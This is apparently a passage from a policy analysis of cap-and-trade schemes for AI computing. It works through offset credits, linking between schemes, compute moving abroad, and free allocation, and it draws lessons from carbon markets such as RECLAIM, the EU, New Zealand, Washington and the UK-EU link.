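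Laboratories may dislike this arrangement. CDC Climate Research argued that European companies were directly subsidising their competitors by buying credits from them. A laboratory in a race would be even more reluctant to send money to a foreign rival, which could spend it on research.

Credits are most useful when the allowance price is at the ceiling. At double demand, the authority in the worked example sells 250 extra allowances at $2 million each. If firms may use 62.5 credits, they buy 62.5 fewer extra allowances, and domestic computing stays at 1,250. Each genuine credit then reduces the worldwide total by one, while a bogus credit leaves it unchanged. An authority could therefore refuse credits in normal years and accept a limited number only when the price is at the ceiling, as long as it keeps selling allowances at that price.

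### Limits, discounts and a lower cap

An import limit works only if it is small compared with the gap between the cap and what firms would like to use. Scoop's *Price effect of breaking away from Kyoto Protocol* quotes an expert who thought a 10% limit might have prevented New Zealand's price crash. In the worked example, a limit of 10% of the cap allows each firm 0.8 credits, more than the 0.77 it wants beyond its 8 allowances. The price would therefore fall to 0.003 if the authority gave all its allowances away, but the floor would hold if it auctioned them all with a reserve price of 0.005.

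The effect of a percentage limit also depends on its base. EU governments and the European Parliament agreed in December 2025 that, from 2036, international credits could supply up to five percentage points of the EU's 2040 target, a 90% cut in net emissions from the 1990 level. Using the full five points would let the EU itself emit 15% of its 1990 level instead of 10%, or 50% more. If a compute cap grows every year, a limit based on an early year would instead soon become too small to matter.

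Another remedy is to discount credits by requiring firms to surrender more than one in place of each allowance. If half of all credits are genuine, a two-for-one rate keeps the worldwide total on target. It also raises the cost of replacing an allowance from 0.003 to 0.006, so firms would not use credits at normal demand.

But a discount protects the floor less reliably than a charge that adjusts to the credit price. If credits fell to 0.001, two of them would cost only 0.002. A discount also drives out genuine credits before bogus ones, because at two for one a genuine credit that costs 0.003 to produce becomes too expensive, while a bogus one that costs 0.0005 is still cheap.

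The authority can protect the cap by cancelling an allowance for each credit that firms surrender. With a limit of 0.5 credits per firm, it would issue only 7.5 allowances per firm. Each firm would still perform 8 operations, and the allowance price would stay at 0.0056. Firms would save 0.0026 on each credit. Domestic computing would remain at the cap even if every credit were bogus. The authority would lose the revenue from 0.5 allowances per firm, and credits would no longer relieve a shortage.

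New Zealand has adopted a version of this rule. It currently accepts no overseas units, but Leining reports that any future imports would have to fit within the overall limit on supply. When the government calculates how many units to auction, it allows for the number of overseas units it has approved.

Article 6 of the Paris Agreement lets countries trade emission reductions under common accounting rules, according to the European Commission. A country that sells a reduction must add it back to its own emissions, so that buyer and seller cannot both count it. This adjustment does not make the reduction additional if the seller's target was too loose.

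### Unused quota as a compute credit

No government is known to have issued compute credits, but the simplest kind one could certify is its country's unused quota. Suppose the home country uses its full 1,000 allowances, and a second country has a cap of 500 but would use only 300 even without trading. The second country sells the other 200 as credits. Firms at home then use 200 more while use abroad stays at 300, so the two countries' total use rises from 1,300 to 1,500.

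Without the trade, 200 of those allowances would have stayed unused, like the hot air in Eastern Europe, although the seller can point out that 1,500 is the sum of the two caps. Bornstein and Bedi describe how American export rules limited Chinese developers' access to advanced chips. A country in that position might have quota to spare because it could not buy the hardware, rather than because it had shown restraint.

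If firms in the seller's own market pay almost nothing for allowances, the cap there is not restraining anyone. The importing authority could therefore accept quota only from countries where the price had been above its own price floor for a year before exports began. It would have to use the earlier price because export demand would raise the price even where the cap restrained no one. Units that passed this test would rarely be cheap, which would remove much of the reason to import them.

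Rules on unused quota should also cover later years, because a laboratory could postpone a training run until the following year and the selling country could then raise its cap to make room for it. The importing authority should therefore accept quota only from countries that have fixed their caps several years ahead, and should deduct any later increase from the credits it accepts.

### Retired chips as a compute credit

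A credit could instead certify that an owner has destroyed working chips. At the speed assumed earlier, about 79 H100s running for a year would use one allowance, so destroying them could earn one credit for each year they would otherwise have run. If owners normally replace chips after five years, destroying four-year-old chips should earn credit for only one year.

The market price of computing helps in judging whether the chips would have run without the credit. At October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour, a year's use of 79 H100s rents for about $1.9 million. An owner with paying customers would be unlikely to give up that income for a $600,000 credit, even after electricity and other running costs are subtracted. At that credit price, sellers would mostly offer chips that were old, faulty or idle. A very low credit price would therefore suggest that the reductions were not additional.

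Destroying chips is permanent, and an inspector can watch it happen, but the owner can buy new chips with the proceeds and may even end up with more computing than before. If a shortage of electricity limits what a data centre can run, scrapping its old chips frees power for new ones. If the new chips perform twice as many operations per watt, the centre's computing doubles while it earns credits for the old ones. To prevent this, the importing authority could issue credits only when the country's total installed capacity falls, or require the owner to give up the power supply along with the chips.

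### Use below a baseline as a compute credit

A firm could also earn credits for using less computing than its baseline, which is a regulator's estimate of what it would otherwise have used. Bornstein and Bedi contrast such programmes with a cap because the number of credits has no limit and can keep rising as new companies stay below their baselines.

A baseline can produce bogus credits even if it is right on average. Suppose ten foreign laboratories each have a baseline of 100 allowances' worth of computing. Five plan to use 80 and five 120, so the baseline matches the average. The five smaller users earn 20 credits each, or 100 in total, without changing their plans. If participation is voluntary, the five larger users owe nothing. In the compulsory version that Bornstein and Bedi describe, the larger users would have to buy those 100 credits, leaving none to export.

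Rapid growth makes the baseline harder to estimate. If a laboratory used 100 units last year and the regulator expects fourfold growth, the baseline is 400. If the laboratory had always planned only to double its computing, it would use 200 units and earn 200 credits, twice its use the year before.

Better algorithms complicate the second test, whether the reduction lasts. A laboratory that learns to train the same model with half the operations would fall below its baseline and earn credits, although its model would be just as capable. The buyer could then use the credits to train another model. A regulator worried about electricity would still see a real saving as long as the laboratory did not fill its idle chips with other work, but a regulator worried about capabilities would be granting credits without any restraint in return.

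A laboratory that postponed a training run would also earn credits in one year and exceed its baseline in the next. The regulator could measure use over several years and issue credits only at the end, or issue them earlier and require the laboratory to repay them if its use rebounds. Any repayment should be in home allowances. New Zealand's forest owners profited by receiving valuable units and repaying them with cheap credits.

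Even a real cut in compute use abroad compensates only for harms that add up across countries. Idling a data centre that runs on hydropower does not make up for the emissions of one that burns gas. Restraint by others, whether abroad or at home, cannot undo a dangerous training run. A compute authority should therefore bar outside credits from high-stakes training, whatever it decides for other uses.

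## Linked schemes and compute moved abroad

Linked schemes accept every allowance the others issue, which goes further than accepting outside credits. Firms buy wherever allowances are cheapest, so the schemes come to share a single price. Each scheme's price bounds also affect the others, and the government willing to sell at the lowest price can set the price for all of them.

### The lowest ceiling

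In this example, two compute schemes of equal size each have a cap of 8 operations per firm. Scheme A has double its normal demand and a hard price ceiling of 0.010. Scheme B has normal demand and a hard price ceiling of 0.006. Without a link, A's price is at its ceiling and each of its firms performs 10 operations, while each of B's firms performs 8 at a price of 0.0056. One firm from each scheme together perform 18 operations.

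If the schemes link, the price would be 0.0128 without any ceilings. But B's authority sells unlimited allowances at 0.006, and A's firms can now use them, so nobody pays more than that. A and B together perform 19.1 operations. B sells the extra 3.1 allowances and keeps the revenue.

| Arrangement | Price in A | Price in B | Used in A | Used in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart | 0.010 | 0.0056 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
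| Linked, ceilings of 0.010 and 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 11.18 | 7.91 | 19.09 |
| Linked, both ceilings at 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 10 | 7.07 | 17.07 |
| Linked, no ceilings | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 9.37 | 6.63 | 16 |

With 125 firms in each scheme and the dollar values used earlier, B sells about 386 extra allowances at $1.2 million each and earns $463 million. A would have earned $500 million by selling allowances at its own ceiling price, but now sells none.

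Linking alone does not raise total computing. With both ceilings at 0.010, it reduces the total from 18 to 17.07, because B's allowances meet part of A's demand before anyone needs extra ones. B's firms would dislike this, since their price would rise from 0.0056 to 0.010. A limited reserve in B would have nearly the same result. If B sells only 1 extra allowance per firm at 0.006, A's firms help exhaust that reserve and the price rises to A's ceiling.

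B earns more with a low ceiling than with a shared one if it gives its ordinary allowances away, but less if it auctions them all. If B auctions them, it earns about $1.7 billion with its $1.2 million ceiling and at least $2 billion with a shared ceiling of $2 million. It would still have an incentive to undercut A by a few dollars and collect all the ceiling revenue. If B gives them away, it earns only from ceiling sales, which raise $463 million at the low ceiling and at most $268 million at the shared one.

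A cannot solve the problem by refusing only the extra allowances, because B's firms would use those themselves and export their ordinary ones. Similarly, if B accepts cheap outside credits, its firms can surrender those and sell their allowances to A. The members therefore have to agree on ceilings and credit rules, or on the total number of allowances each may issue.

### When one floor holds for all

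Suppose demand in both schemes drops to half its normal level. A has an auction reserve price of $1 million and B has no floor. At $1 million, firms in the two schemes together want about 1,440 allowances. B sells its full 1,000, A sells the remaining 440, and the price stays at $1 million in both schemes. Without the link, B's allowances would be worthless and A would sell 720, so A supports B's price at the expense of its own auction revenue.

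The floor holds only while the other members supply fewer allowances than firms would buy at the floor price. If B had issued 1,500 allowances, the price would have fallen to about $780,000 and A would have sold none. Banked allowances in B have the same effect.

A could instead promise to buy unlimited allowances at $1 million, which would support the price in both schemes however many B issued. But A's taxpayers would be paying for B's surplus, and B could profit by issuing more. A top-up charge avoids this danger but raises costs only for A's firms. A shared reserve price at joint auctions divides the burden more evenly. In the original slump, each government would sell 720 allowances and keep 280.

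### Exchange rates, one-way links and exits

Governments can protect a price ceiling by setting an exchange rate between allowances. If A counts two of B's allowances as one, B's ceiling limits A's price to 0.012, which is above A's own ceiling. But if one of A's allowances also counts as two in B, B's firms can buy from A at 0.010 and pay 0.005 per operation. They then perform 8.17 operations each, which raises the total for the pair from 18 to 18.17. Any rate other than one for one raises or lowers the total amount of computing when a firm uses an allowance from the other scheme.

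Linked schemes that count different things need an exchange rate between their permits. At the speed assumed earlier, 40% of peak, 79 H100s running for a year use one allowance of 10^24 operations, so a scheme that counts chips might treat that allowance as 79 chip permits. If laboratories run their chips at 50% of peak, those 79 chips perform a quarter more operations than the allowance permits, so firms would exchange allowances for chip permits to get the extra computation.

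In a one-way link, only one scheme accepts the other's allowances. If only A accepts them, total use in the first example is still 19.1, because allowances flow only from B to A even in a two-way link. If only B accepts them, no allowances move, because A's allowances cost nearly twice as much as B's. A government considering a one-way link should therefore look closely at the exporter's ceiling, even if it has no concerns about the exporter's cap.

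The agreement also needs a rule for foreign allowances when a member leaves. Suppose allowances trade at a shared price of $2 million, but B's would fall to $1.1 million if the schemes separated. Traders who see a one-in-five chance of separation before the surrender date will pay about $1.8 million for B's allowances, even though the law treats them as equal to A's. One workable rule is for A to accept the B allowances its firms hold on the day either side gives notice, and to refuse any that arrive later. This protects earlier buyers and avoids the long stockpiling that New Zealand allowed before it stopped accepting Kyoto credits.

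### California, Québec and Washington

California and Québec linked their carbon markets on 1 January 2014 and made their allowances interchangeable. They hold joint auctions with a single reserve price, the higher of the two governments' floors after currency conversion, so neither government can undercut the other's floor at auction. They also keep the prices at which they release reserve allowances closely aligned.

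Washington designed its market to fit this arrangement, and its first reserve price in 2023 was within a few cents of California's lowest tier that year. The three governments signed an agreement on 25 June 2026 to accept one another's allowances and offset credits, according to Mondaq's *California's Cap-and-Invest Overhaul and the Expansion of North America's Largest Carbon Market* (2026). The agreement also calls for common auction procedures and regular consultation, which Mondaq's *Carbon Quarterly* describes as a way to stop traders from exploiting differences in how strict the rules are.

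Washington finished its rule changes in September (Washington Governor's Office, *Washington Governor Bob Ferguson and California Governor Gavin Newsom take next steps*, 2026). California's governor also published the findings about Washington's market that state law requires, and the states hope to hold their first joint auctions in 2027 (Los Angeles Times, *California and Washington to join forces on carbon markets*, 2026). Mondaq relays the view that mid-to-late 2027 or early 2028 is more realistic. California's regulator still had to write and approve its linking rules, and Québec's National Assembly had to approve the agreement. Even though the schemes were designed to match, linking them will have taken at least six years from Washington's 2021 law.

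### The UK and the EU

The UK left the EU's carbon market at the end of 2020 and opened its own in 2021. On 20 November 2026 the two sides announced an agreement to link the two markets. From 1 January 2028, firms should be able to use allowances from either scheme in both, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK-EU ETS linking agreement* (2026), published before the legal text. The first joint surrender deadline would be 30 September 2028, for emissions in 2027.

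Both sides still have to ratify the deal. According to Mint's *EU Close to Deal to Link UK Carbon Market After Brexit Split*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, the deal's entry into force also depends on two unrelated agreements, one on food and plant health and the other on youth mobility, though the parties may apply it provisionally before then.

The EU adjusts supply according to the number of unused allowances, while the UK has relied on an auction reserve price and a discretionary response to price spikes. In a decision for an unlinked UK scheme, the UK ETS Authority, which runs the British market, raised the reserve price from £22 to £28 for 2026 and chose to increase it with inflation afterwards. It kept the price-spike mechanism and rejected a reserve triggered by quantity. The Authority acknowledged in its impact assessment that a link would put these choices up for negotiation.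 EPRG's *Prospects for European carbon pricing and CBAMs* (2026), a presentation from the Cambridge energy policy group, asked how the UK's price bounds could coexist with the EU's reserve.

Bloomberg's sources described a solution similar to the EU's own system. The UK would set up a Market Stability Reserve with at least 29.5 million allowances. Before 2030 the two sides would adjust it to at least 6.7% of the size of the EU's reserve in 2029. If the EU's reserve held 700 million allowances, the UK's would need about 47 million. From 2031 the UK could issue no more than 7.1% as many allowances as the EU. That limit would prevent the UK from selling large numbers of extra allowances to its partner's firms, as scheme B does in the example.

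The Bloomberg report does not mention the £28 reserve price or the mechanism for price spikes. If the UK kept the reserve price, that alone could not support the joint market. Withholding every UK allowance in 2031 would cut that year's joint supply by less than 7%, and firms could still use EU allowances saved from earlier years. The UK would lose auction revenue with little effect on the price. Its extra tax of £18 a ton on fossil-fuel power stations applies whatever the joint price is, but the government has signalled that the tax will end in April 2028, according to *What are the UK and EU carbon markets* (2026).

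The same explainer gives prices of about £60 a ton in the UK and €82 in the EU, or roughly $79 and $90. The gap had already narrowed after the two sides committed to a link in 2025. S&P Global reported that year that the prospect of an EU-style reserve, which would tighten supply, was supporting UK prices. A compute authority that announces a link should expect its price to start moving towards its partner's well before any allowances are traded between the two schemes.

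Links can also connect schemes that have not negotiated with each other. Business Quarter's *UK–EU carbon agreement targets industrial export costs* (2026) notes that British firms will be able to use Swiss allowances because Switzerland already has a link with the EU. In a chain of compute schemes, a hard price ceiling in one would limit the price in all of them. Each member would therefore want a veto over its partners' later links.

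Supporters of all these links expect a larger market to make trading easier and prices steadier. That benefit may be smaller for compute, because the same few AI companies might be the main buyers in every linked scheme, whereas the EU's market covers around 10,000 facilities. Adding countries would then add few independent traders.

### Compute that moves

Laboratories can connect two schemes without any agreement between them by moving computing from one to the other. If an allowance costs $2 million in A and B's price ceiling is $1.2 million, a laboratory saves at least $800,000, before moving costs, on each allowance's worth of computing it moves from A to B. B then sells extra allowances at its ceiling, much as it would if the schemes were linked. If the laboratory moves its computing somewhere with no scheme, it avoids the whole allowance price. The movement of regulated activity to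 places the cap does not cover is called leakage.

A laboratory can move some work abroad quickly by renting chips from a foreign cloud company. Training suits this well because it runs for weeks without a fast connection to users. Serving a finished model is harder to move if users need instant replies or the law requires their data to stay in the country. Building an overseas data centre takes much longer because the owner needs land, power and chips.

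A laboratory can also split one training run among data centres in several countries, though slow connections between them reduce efficiency. If a run needs 300 allowances' worth of computing and the laboratory does two-thirds of it abroad, it surrenders only 100 allowances at home. A laboratory could avoid a limit on individual runs in the same way unless the limit also counted the computing done abroad.

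Limited chip supply slows the move of compute abroad at first. If foreign chips are already in use, new customers bid up rents until moving no longer saves money. But chips left idle at home would then earn more abroad, so their owners would want to ship them there. Export licences can block those shipments and direct new chips elsewhere, though they do less to stop laboratories from renting chips already abroad over the internet.

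### Why a floor adds to leakage

Under a plain cap, leakage partly corrects itself. When firms move computing abroad, demand for allowances falls, the price drops, and the remaining firms have less reason to leave. A price floor limits how far the price can drop, so it preserves more of the incentive to leave.

Suppose demand in the 2030 scheme is normal. Assume, for illustration, that the extra cost of running an allowance's worth of computing abroad is spread evenly across workloads from nothing to $4 million. If no work could move abroad, the allowance price would be $1.1 million and a floor of $1 million would have no effect. Once work can move, the price under a plain cap falls to about $460,000, so the floor would take effect.

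| Floor | Allowances used at home | Computing moved abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 135 | 1,135 |
| $1 million | 765 | 281 | 1,046 |
| $2 million | 442 | 518 | 960 |

Raising the floor still reduces total computing, because moving it abroad is expensive, but the share done abroad rises from 12% to 27% and then to 54%. A regulator worried about energy use may find this worthwhile because the total falls, but one worried about dangerous capabilities could no longer see more than half the computing. Doubling the floor from $1 million to $2 million would also raise auction revenue only from $765 million to $884 million.

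The incentive to move compute abroad could be far stronger under a price floor than under the data-centre electricity tax of $0.052 per kilowatt-hour that Bornstein and Bedi oppose. An H100 with its share of server equipment and cooling uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the tax would add about 7 cents an hour to the cost of running one. A $1 million floor would add $1.44 an hour, about twenty times as much, to an October rental price of $2.74.

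### Free allocation

Free allowances discourage firms from leaving only if firms that leave lose them. Bornstein and Bedi chose benchmarking, which ties a firm's allowances to its output. The other common method is grandfathering, which gives a firm allowances for a shrinking fraction of its historical use.

Suppose an allowance costs $1 million and running the same computing abroad would cost a firm an extra $600,000. Under the benchmark, the firm receives 0.9 of an allowance for each allowance's worth of computing it does at home.

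| Rule | Extra cost at home | Extra cost abroad | Cheaper place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | $1.0m | $0.6m | Abroad |
| Grandfathering | $1.0m | $0.6m | Abroad |
| Benchmarking | $0.1m | $0.6m | Home |
| Charge on the user, wherever the chips are | $1.0m | $1.6m | Home |

Grandfathering doesn't deter the firm from moving if it keeps its allocation afterward, because it can sell the allowances it no longer needs. The authority would have to withdraw them when the computing leaves. Benchmarking works because it refunds 90% of the allowance price, so in this example the firm would move only if the price exceeded $6 million. An assistance factor above 1 would increase the refund.

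Like the rolling average described earlier, the refund removes most of the firm's reason to compute less, which defeats the purpose of a scheme meant to limit computing.

### Charging the user

An authority could instead require any company serving domestic users to surrender allowances for the computing it does for them, even if the chips are overseas. California has a similar rule for electricity, which requires firms that import power into the state to surrender allowances for the emissions from generating it.

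Companies could still reduce the bill by changing which data centres serve which users. Suppose a company has two data centres with equal output, one using 0.8 megawatts per unit of output and the other 1.2. Its domestic and foreign users each need 100 units. If each data centre serves both groups equally, domestic users account for 100 megawatts. Assigning them all to the efficient data centre cuts that figure to 80 without saving any power. Electricity regulators call this resource shuffling. A charge on operations would be harder to avoid this way than Bornstein and Bedi's allowances, which count power.

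Training needs a separate rule because one run can serve users in many countries. The authority could require allowances for the whole run before the model goes on sale, minus any the developer has surrendered under a comparable scheme. If foreign logs were unavailable, it could assume a high figure for the compute used and let the developer prove a lower one. A laboratory that trained abroad and used the model only for its own research would avoid a charge based on sales. To include such laboratories, the authority would have to cover all computing by companies based in the country, which would give those companies a reason to move their headquarters abroad too.

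Such a rule can also encourage linking, as carbon border charges on the emissions embodied in imported goods show. The Umweltbundesamt (2026), Germany's environment agency, counts these charges among the main reasons for the UK–EU link. The EU's charge covers about £6.5 billion of British exports. According to Mint, EU law exempts a country only if it has a full link and effective carbon pricing without preferential rebates. A compute authority would need a similar ban on rebates, since a foreign government could otherwise charge its laboratories $1 million per allowance and return the money as a research subsidy.

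The EU is phasing out free allowances for products its border charge covers, and the UK plans to follow the same timetable from 2028, according to Business Quarter. A compute authority with a user charge could likewise auction allowances that it would otherwise give away to keep firms from moving abroad. The charge would not help domestic companies compete for customers abroad, where rivals might face no charge on their computing.

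### Conditions on chip exports

Export conditions can cover computing that a user charge misses, including work for foreign customers and internal research. A chip-exporting country could license sales only to data centres that report their use and surrender allowances, either to the exporting country or under a linked scheme. The buyer would then face the allowance price abroad as well as at home, so it would not save on allowances by moving.

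The condition would apply only to chips sold after it took effect, and a buyer could break it once the chips arrived. Inspections and the threat of losing future supplies would give the exporter some leverage, but less if another country could supply comparable chips without conditions.

Restricting hardware can also speed up the search for efficiency. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American chip export rules, tightened in 2022, 2023 and 2024, pushed Chinese developers towards more efficient methods, and that DeepSeek matched leading models at a fraction of their training and inference costs. Their argument supports efficiency incentives, but it also suggests that export conditions may not contain dangerous models. Once a developer publishes such methods, developers under every cap can use them.

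## Whether governments keep the cap when prices move

An exporter can cut off a buyer that breaks its conditions, but nobody has the same hold over the government that sets the cap. If allowances become very expensive, the government can issue more of them, exempt its largest firms or repeal the scheme. People who ask whether a cap is credible may have three different things in mind:

- The total is credible if the authority issues no more allowances than it announced.
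- The rules are credible if firms expect them to last long enough to plan around.
- The protection is credible if the limit still restrains the risk it was set for.

A price ceiling can make it less certain that computing stays within the cap but more likely that the government keeps the scheme's rules. In the 2030 scheme at double demand, firms use 1,000 allowances under a plain cap and pay $4.25 million for each. Without any scheme, they would do 1,768 allowances' worth of computing. If q is the probability that the government abandons the plain cap at that price, expected computing is 1,000 + 768q. With a hard ceiling of $2 million it is 1,250, so the ceiling leads to less computing on average if q is above about 33%. If the scheme with a ceiling also has a one-in-ten chance of repeal, q must be above about 39%.

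The average is a poor guide when harm rises suddenly. If harm jumps at 9.5 operations per firm, as in the earlier example, selling allowances at the ceiling price takes firms past that point every time demand doubles, whereas under a plain cap they pass it only if the government repeals the cap. In that case, the plain cap protects better unless repeal is certain.

Nobody can measure q for compute. Pollution markets provide some cases, but they differ in too many ways to serve as controlled comparisons.

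### Southern California's smog market

South Coast AQMD, the air regulator for greater Los Angeles, opened a market called RECLAIM in 1994 to reduce smog-forming nitrogen oxides. About 350 facilities received tradable credits, and the supply shrank every year until 2003. Each credit expired at the end of its year, so firms could not bank them. The rules had no price ceiling. If the average price passed $15,000 a ton, officials only had to propose changes to the programme, according to South Coast AQMD's *Report on Potential Backstop Measures to Stabilize NOx RECLAIM Trading Credits Prices* (2001).

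The average price of credits for the year 2000 rose from $4,284 a ton in 1999 to $45,609 in 2000. Demand for electricity had jumped while drought reduced hydropower, so companies restarted old, dirty boilers. Power producers held about 14% of the year's allocations but bought 67% of the credits that traded at a price and expired that December.

Power generators could afford the credits because California's electricity market paid every generator the price of the most expensive bid it accepted, and that bid often included the cost of credits. Slides by Wyman, a practitioner, cite a draft estimate from state energy officials that this added between $500 million and $2 billion to the cost of power in the summer of 2000. Manufacturers such as aluminium producers found it harder to pass on the cost of credits.

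The regulator separated power plants from the other participants and, with few exceptions, stopped them from using credits bought after 11 January 2001 to cover their emissions. On 6 February an executive order let them exceed their allocations if they paid a fee. South Coast AQMD's *Adopt Proposed Changes to RECLAIM* (2001), the staff's plan for permanent rules, set the fee at $15,000 a ton and committed the money to emission cuts elsewhere. The staff also wanted to deduct any excess emissions from the plant's allocation two years later, and to return the deduction once the regulator had secured replacement cuts. Large plants would have to install pollution controls by 2003 or 2004.

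The board amended the rules in May. By early 2002 the price of credits for 2001 had dropped below $6,000 a ton, according to South Coast AQMD's *Annual RECLAIM Audit Report for 2000 Compliance Year* (2002). The regulator attributed much of the drop to its amendments, but firms were also installing pollution controls in response to the high prices, and the electricity crisis was ending.

RECLAIM's emissions exceeded allocations by more than 5% in 2000, even though the program had no price ceiling to weaken its cap, and 43 facilities went over their limits. South Coast AQMD (2003) reported that the excess in 2001 was only 28 tons.

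The protection had been weak for years before the spike. EPA's *An Evaluation of the South Coast Air Quality Management District’s Regional Clean* (2002) found that initial allocations were roughly 40–60% above actual emissions in the first two years. Emissions fell by 19% between 1994 and 2000, compared with a projected 65%. Because credits were cheap, firms postponed installing controls, and by 1998 investment in controls was at about a fifth of the expected rate. The regulator disputed parts of this comparison, arguing that the allocations had allowed for economic growth. But a compute cap that starts far above actual use could cause the same delay, and then the same rush for allowances when demand catches up.

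EPA's research team recommended publishing an emergency plan in advance. If firms know they will have to pay $8 a pound in a price spike, they can't expect a complete bailout, and they have a reason to install any controls that cost less. In RECLAIM, firms learned the emergency price only after the emergency had begun. Announcing a ceiling beforehand would have meant admitting that emissions might exceed the cap, but it would have given firms a sounder basis for investment.

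The regulator, South Coast AQMD, later proposed letting power plants trade again. It is now moving RECLAIM's facilities to conventional rules, and its *SSC Quarterly PEP Update* (2026) shows that the transition is still under way. This change came too long after the price spike for the spike alone to explain it.

### Europe's reserve as a source of money

In May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the European Commission proposed raising €20 billion for REPowerEU, its plan to replace Russian fuel, by selling allowances from the Market Stability Reserve. The allowance price, which had been close to €90, fell by about a tenth within days. The EU had no price ceiling, and the price had not met the condition for emergency intervention. The Commission wanted revenue during an energy crisis and had a large stock of valuable allowances.

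Governments and the European Parliament agreed that December to leave the reserve alone. They raised about 60% of the money by selling allowances already assigned to the EU's Innovation Fund, and 40% by bringing forward auctions from later years. The long-term total of allowances therefore stayed the same, but firms had learned that politicians might sell withheld allowances to raise money.

A revenue target also leads the authority to sell more allowances when the price falls, which pushes the price down further. Raising €20 billion takes 250 million allowances at €80 each, but 333 million at €60. A compute authority with a citizens' dividend to fund, as under Plan A, would be tempted to do this every year. Cancelling unsold allowances promptly would leave it with fewer to sell.

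### New Zealand's price settings

New Zealand had a price floor and a reserve, and by 2022 firms had triggered the reserve at three of the previous six auctions. The independent Climate Change Commission concluded that the trigger price was too low for a reserve meant to be used rarely. It recommended raising the 2023 trigger price from NZ$70 to NZ$171, with a second tier at NZ$214, and raising the floor from NZ$32.10 to NZ$60.

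The climate minister agreed, but in November 2022 the Cabinet kept the existing prices, adjusted for inflation, because of the cost to households. According to the High Court judgment that followed, *Lawyers for Climate Action NZ Incorporated v Minister of Climate Change* (Palmer, 2023), ministers knew of a flaw in the existing settings. With the trigger price close to the market price, the settings appeared to encourage firms to bid high to release the reserve and use it up each year.

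The carbon price then fell sharply, which cost the government NZ$1.2 billion in revenue, according to the public broadcaster RNZ (2023). The lawyers who brought the case said the decision would make 35 million extra units available at low prices over five years. The whole reserve for those years was 35.2 million units, so they seem to have assumed that firms would trigger the release of all of it. The falling price made this less likely, but the low reserve price had still weakened confidence in the rules.

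New Zealand law requires the minister to be satisfied that the settings accord with the country's emissions budgets, its Paris pledge and its 2050 target, though it allows justified departures from the budgets and the pledge. The minister admitted that the papers before him had not properly analysed this. In July 2023 the court declared the regulations unlawful and ordered him to reconsider. Twelve days later the government announced a floor of NZ$60 and a trigger of NZ$173 from that December. It also removed 17.6 million units from auctions through 2028, according to Russell McVeagh's *Government increases emissions prices following successful judicial review*.

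Prices rose sharply after the announcement. Lawyers for Climate Action NZ's *Our successful Emissions Trading Scheme Judicial Review* claims that the case added NZ$3 billion to the value of carbon in the market. This is the winning side's own estimate, and firms that had to buy units would regard the increase as a cost. The new floor could not make anyone buy, and the December auction sold nothing, like the other three that year.

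The minister's error was the missing analysis, and he did not concede that the low prices themselves were unlawful. A later cabinet could therefore choose low prices again if it justified them properly. A compute law could similarly require ministers who loosen the price bounds to show that the result still meets a stated limit on computing. But about a year passed between the Cabinet's decision and the first auction under the new settings, and a laboratory can complete a large training run in much less time. Any loosening should take effect only after a waiting period long enough for a court to hear a challenge.

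### Repeal votes and exits

Washington's carbon market had a price floor, two reserve tiers and a hard price ceiling. In August 2023, the ordinary auction cleared at $63.03 per tonne, well above the first reserve tier. Burning a gallon of petrol releases about 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so if suppliers passed on the full cost, drivers paid about 56 cents more per gallon. Opponents collected enough signatures to put repeal on the November 2024 ballot.

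By September 2024 the auction price was $29.88, or 27 cents a gallon. About 62% of voters chose to keep the law, and the December auction cleared at $40.26. Reserve sales may have helped lower the price before the vote, but the threat of repeal and the prospect of a link with California's cheaper market also helped. The law's supporters also raised far more money than its opponents and could point to projects the auctions had paid for. The vote is therefore weak evidence that the reserve saved the scheme.

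Ontario abandoned its carbon market when allowances were cheap. It had linked the market with California's and Québec's in January 2018, and the joint auction that May cleared just above the floor, far below the reserve tiers. Doug Ford won the provincial election in June after promising to scrap the scheme and reduce petrol prices. His government ended trading in July, leaving firms with allowances they could no longer use or sell. Ontario has not revived the market and instead holds large industrial emitters to performance standards.

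Virginia joined RGGI in 2021. Glenn Youngkin, who won the governorship that November, called the scheme a hidden tax on electricity customers, and Virginia left at the end of 2023. RGGI sold allowances from its reserve in December 2021, after his election, so that sale cannot explain his promise to leave. In 2024 a state court ruled that his administration could not withdraw without the legislature. A new governor who favoured membership took office in January 2026, and the state returned in July.

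Pennsylvania adopted rules to join RGGI in 2022, but a court blocked them and in 2023 held that the charge for allowances was an unconstitutional tax. The legislature repealed the rules in a November 2025 budget deal while an appeal was pending. Pennsylvania never took part in an auction, so the price bounds never applied there.

| Case | Price bounds | Price when the dispute began | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
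| RECLAIM | None, only a review trigger | Far above the review trigger | Power plants removed from trading |
| EU | No floor or ceiling | Emergency condition not met | Reserve spared, some auctions brought forward |
| New Zealand | Floor and reserve | At the reserve trigger | Low settings overturned |
| Washington | Floor, reserve and hard ceiling | Above the first reserve tier | Repeal failed |
| Ontario | Floor and reserve | Just above the floor | Scheme ended |
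| Virginia | Floor and reserve | Below the reserve trigger | Left, then returned |
| Pennsylvania | Would have had RGGI's bounds | No allowances sold | Never joined |

Price bounds are unlikely to decide whether a compute-allowance scheme survives. Washington kept its market after the price reached more than four times the level at which Ontario abandoned its own. A change of government explains the exits of Ontario and Virginia better than price does. RECLAIM supports the narrower claim that a regulator without a plan for a price spike may have to improvise one under pressure from its largest firms.

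### Pressure from a few large buyers

Under a compute cap, those firms would probably be a handful of laboratories and cloud companies, and some of them could profit from a high price. Suppose a cloud company uses 200 allowances and received 170 of them free. If the allowance price rises by $1 million and rents rise to match, the company pays $30 million more for the allowances it buys and earns $200 million more from customers. It would lobby against extra allowances, while a laboratory that buys most of its allowances would lobby for them.

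The cloud company could also create the shortage by hoarding allowances. This would raise rents for its competitors' customers as well as its own, much as expensive credits raised the income of every Californian generator. Ministers would see a price spike and might release more allowances to everyone, even though firms already held enough. Before ministers decide, the authority should publish how many unused allowances each large firm holds and enforce limits on those holdings.

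Security arguments may be harder to resist than lobbying. During California's electricity crisis, plant owners told the regulator that they could not shut down because the grid operator had ordered them to run. Within weeks, the regulator let them exceed their emissions limits. A defence ministry that believed a foreign rival was ahead could make a similar case for computing. A price ceiling would not satisfy the ministry if it wanted more computing than the rival whatever the price.

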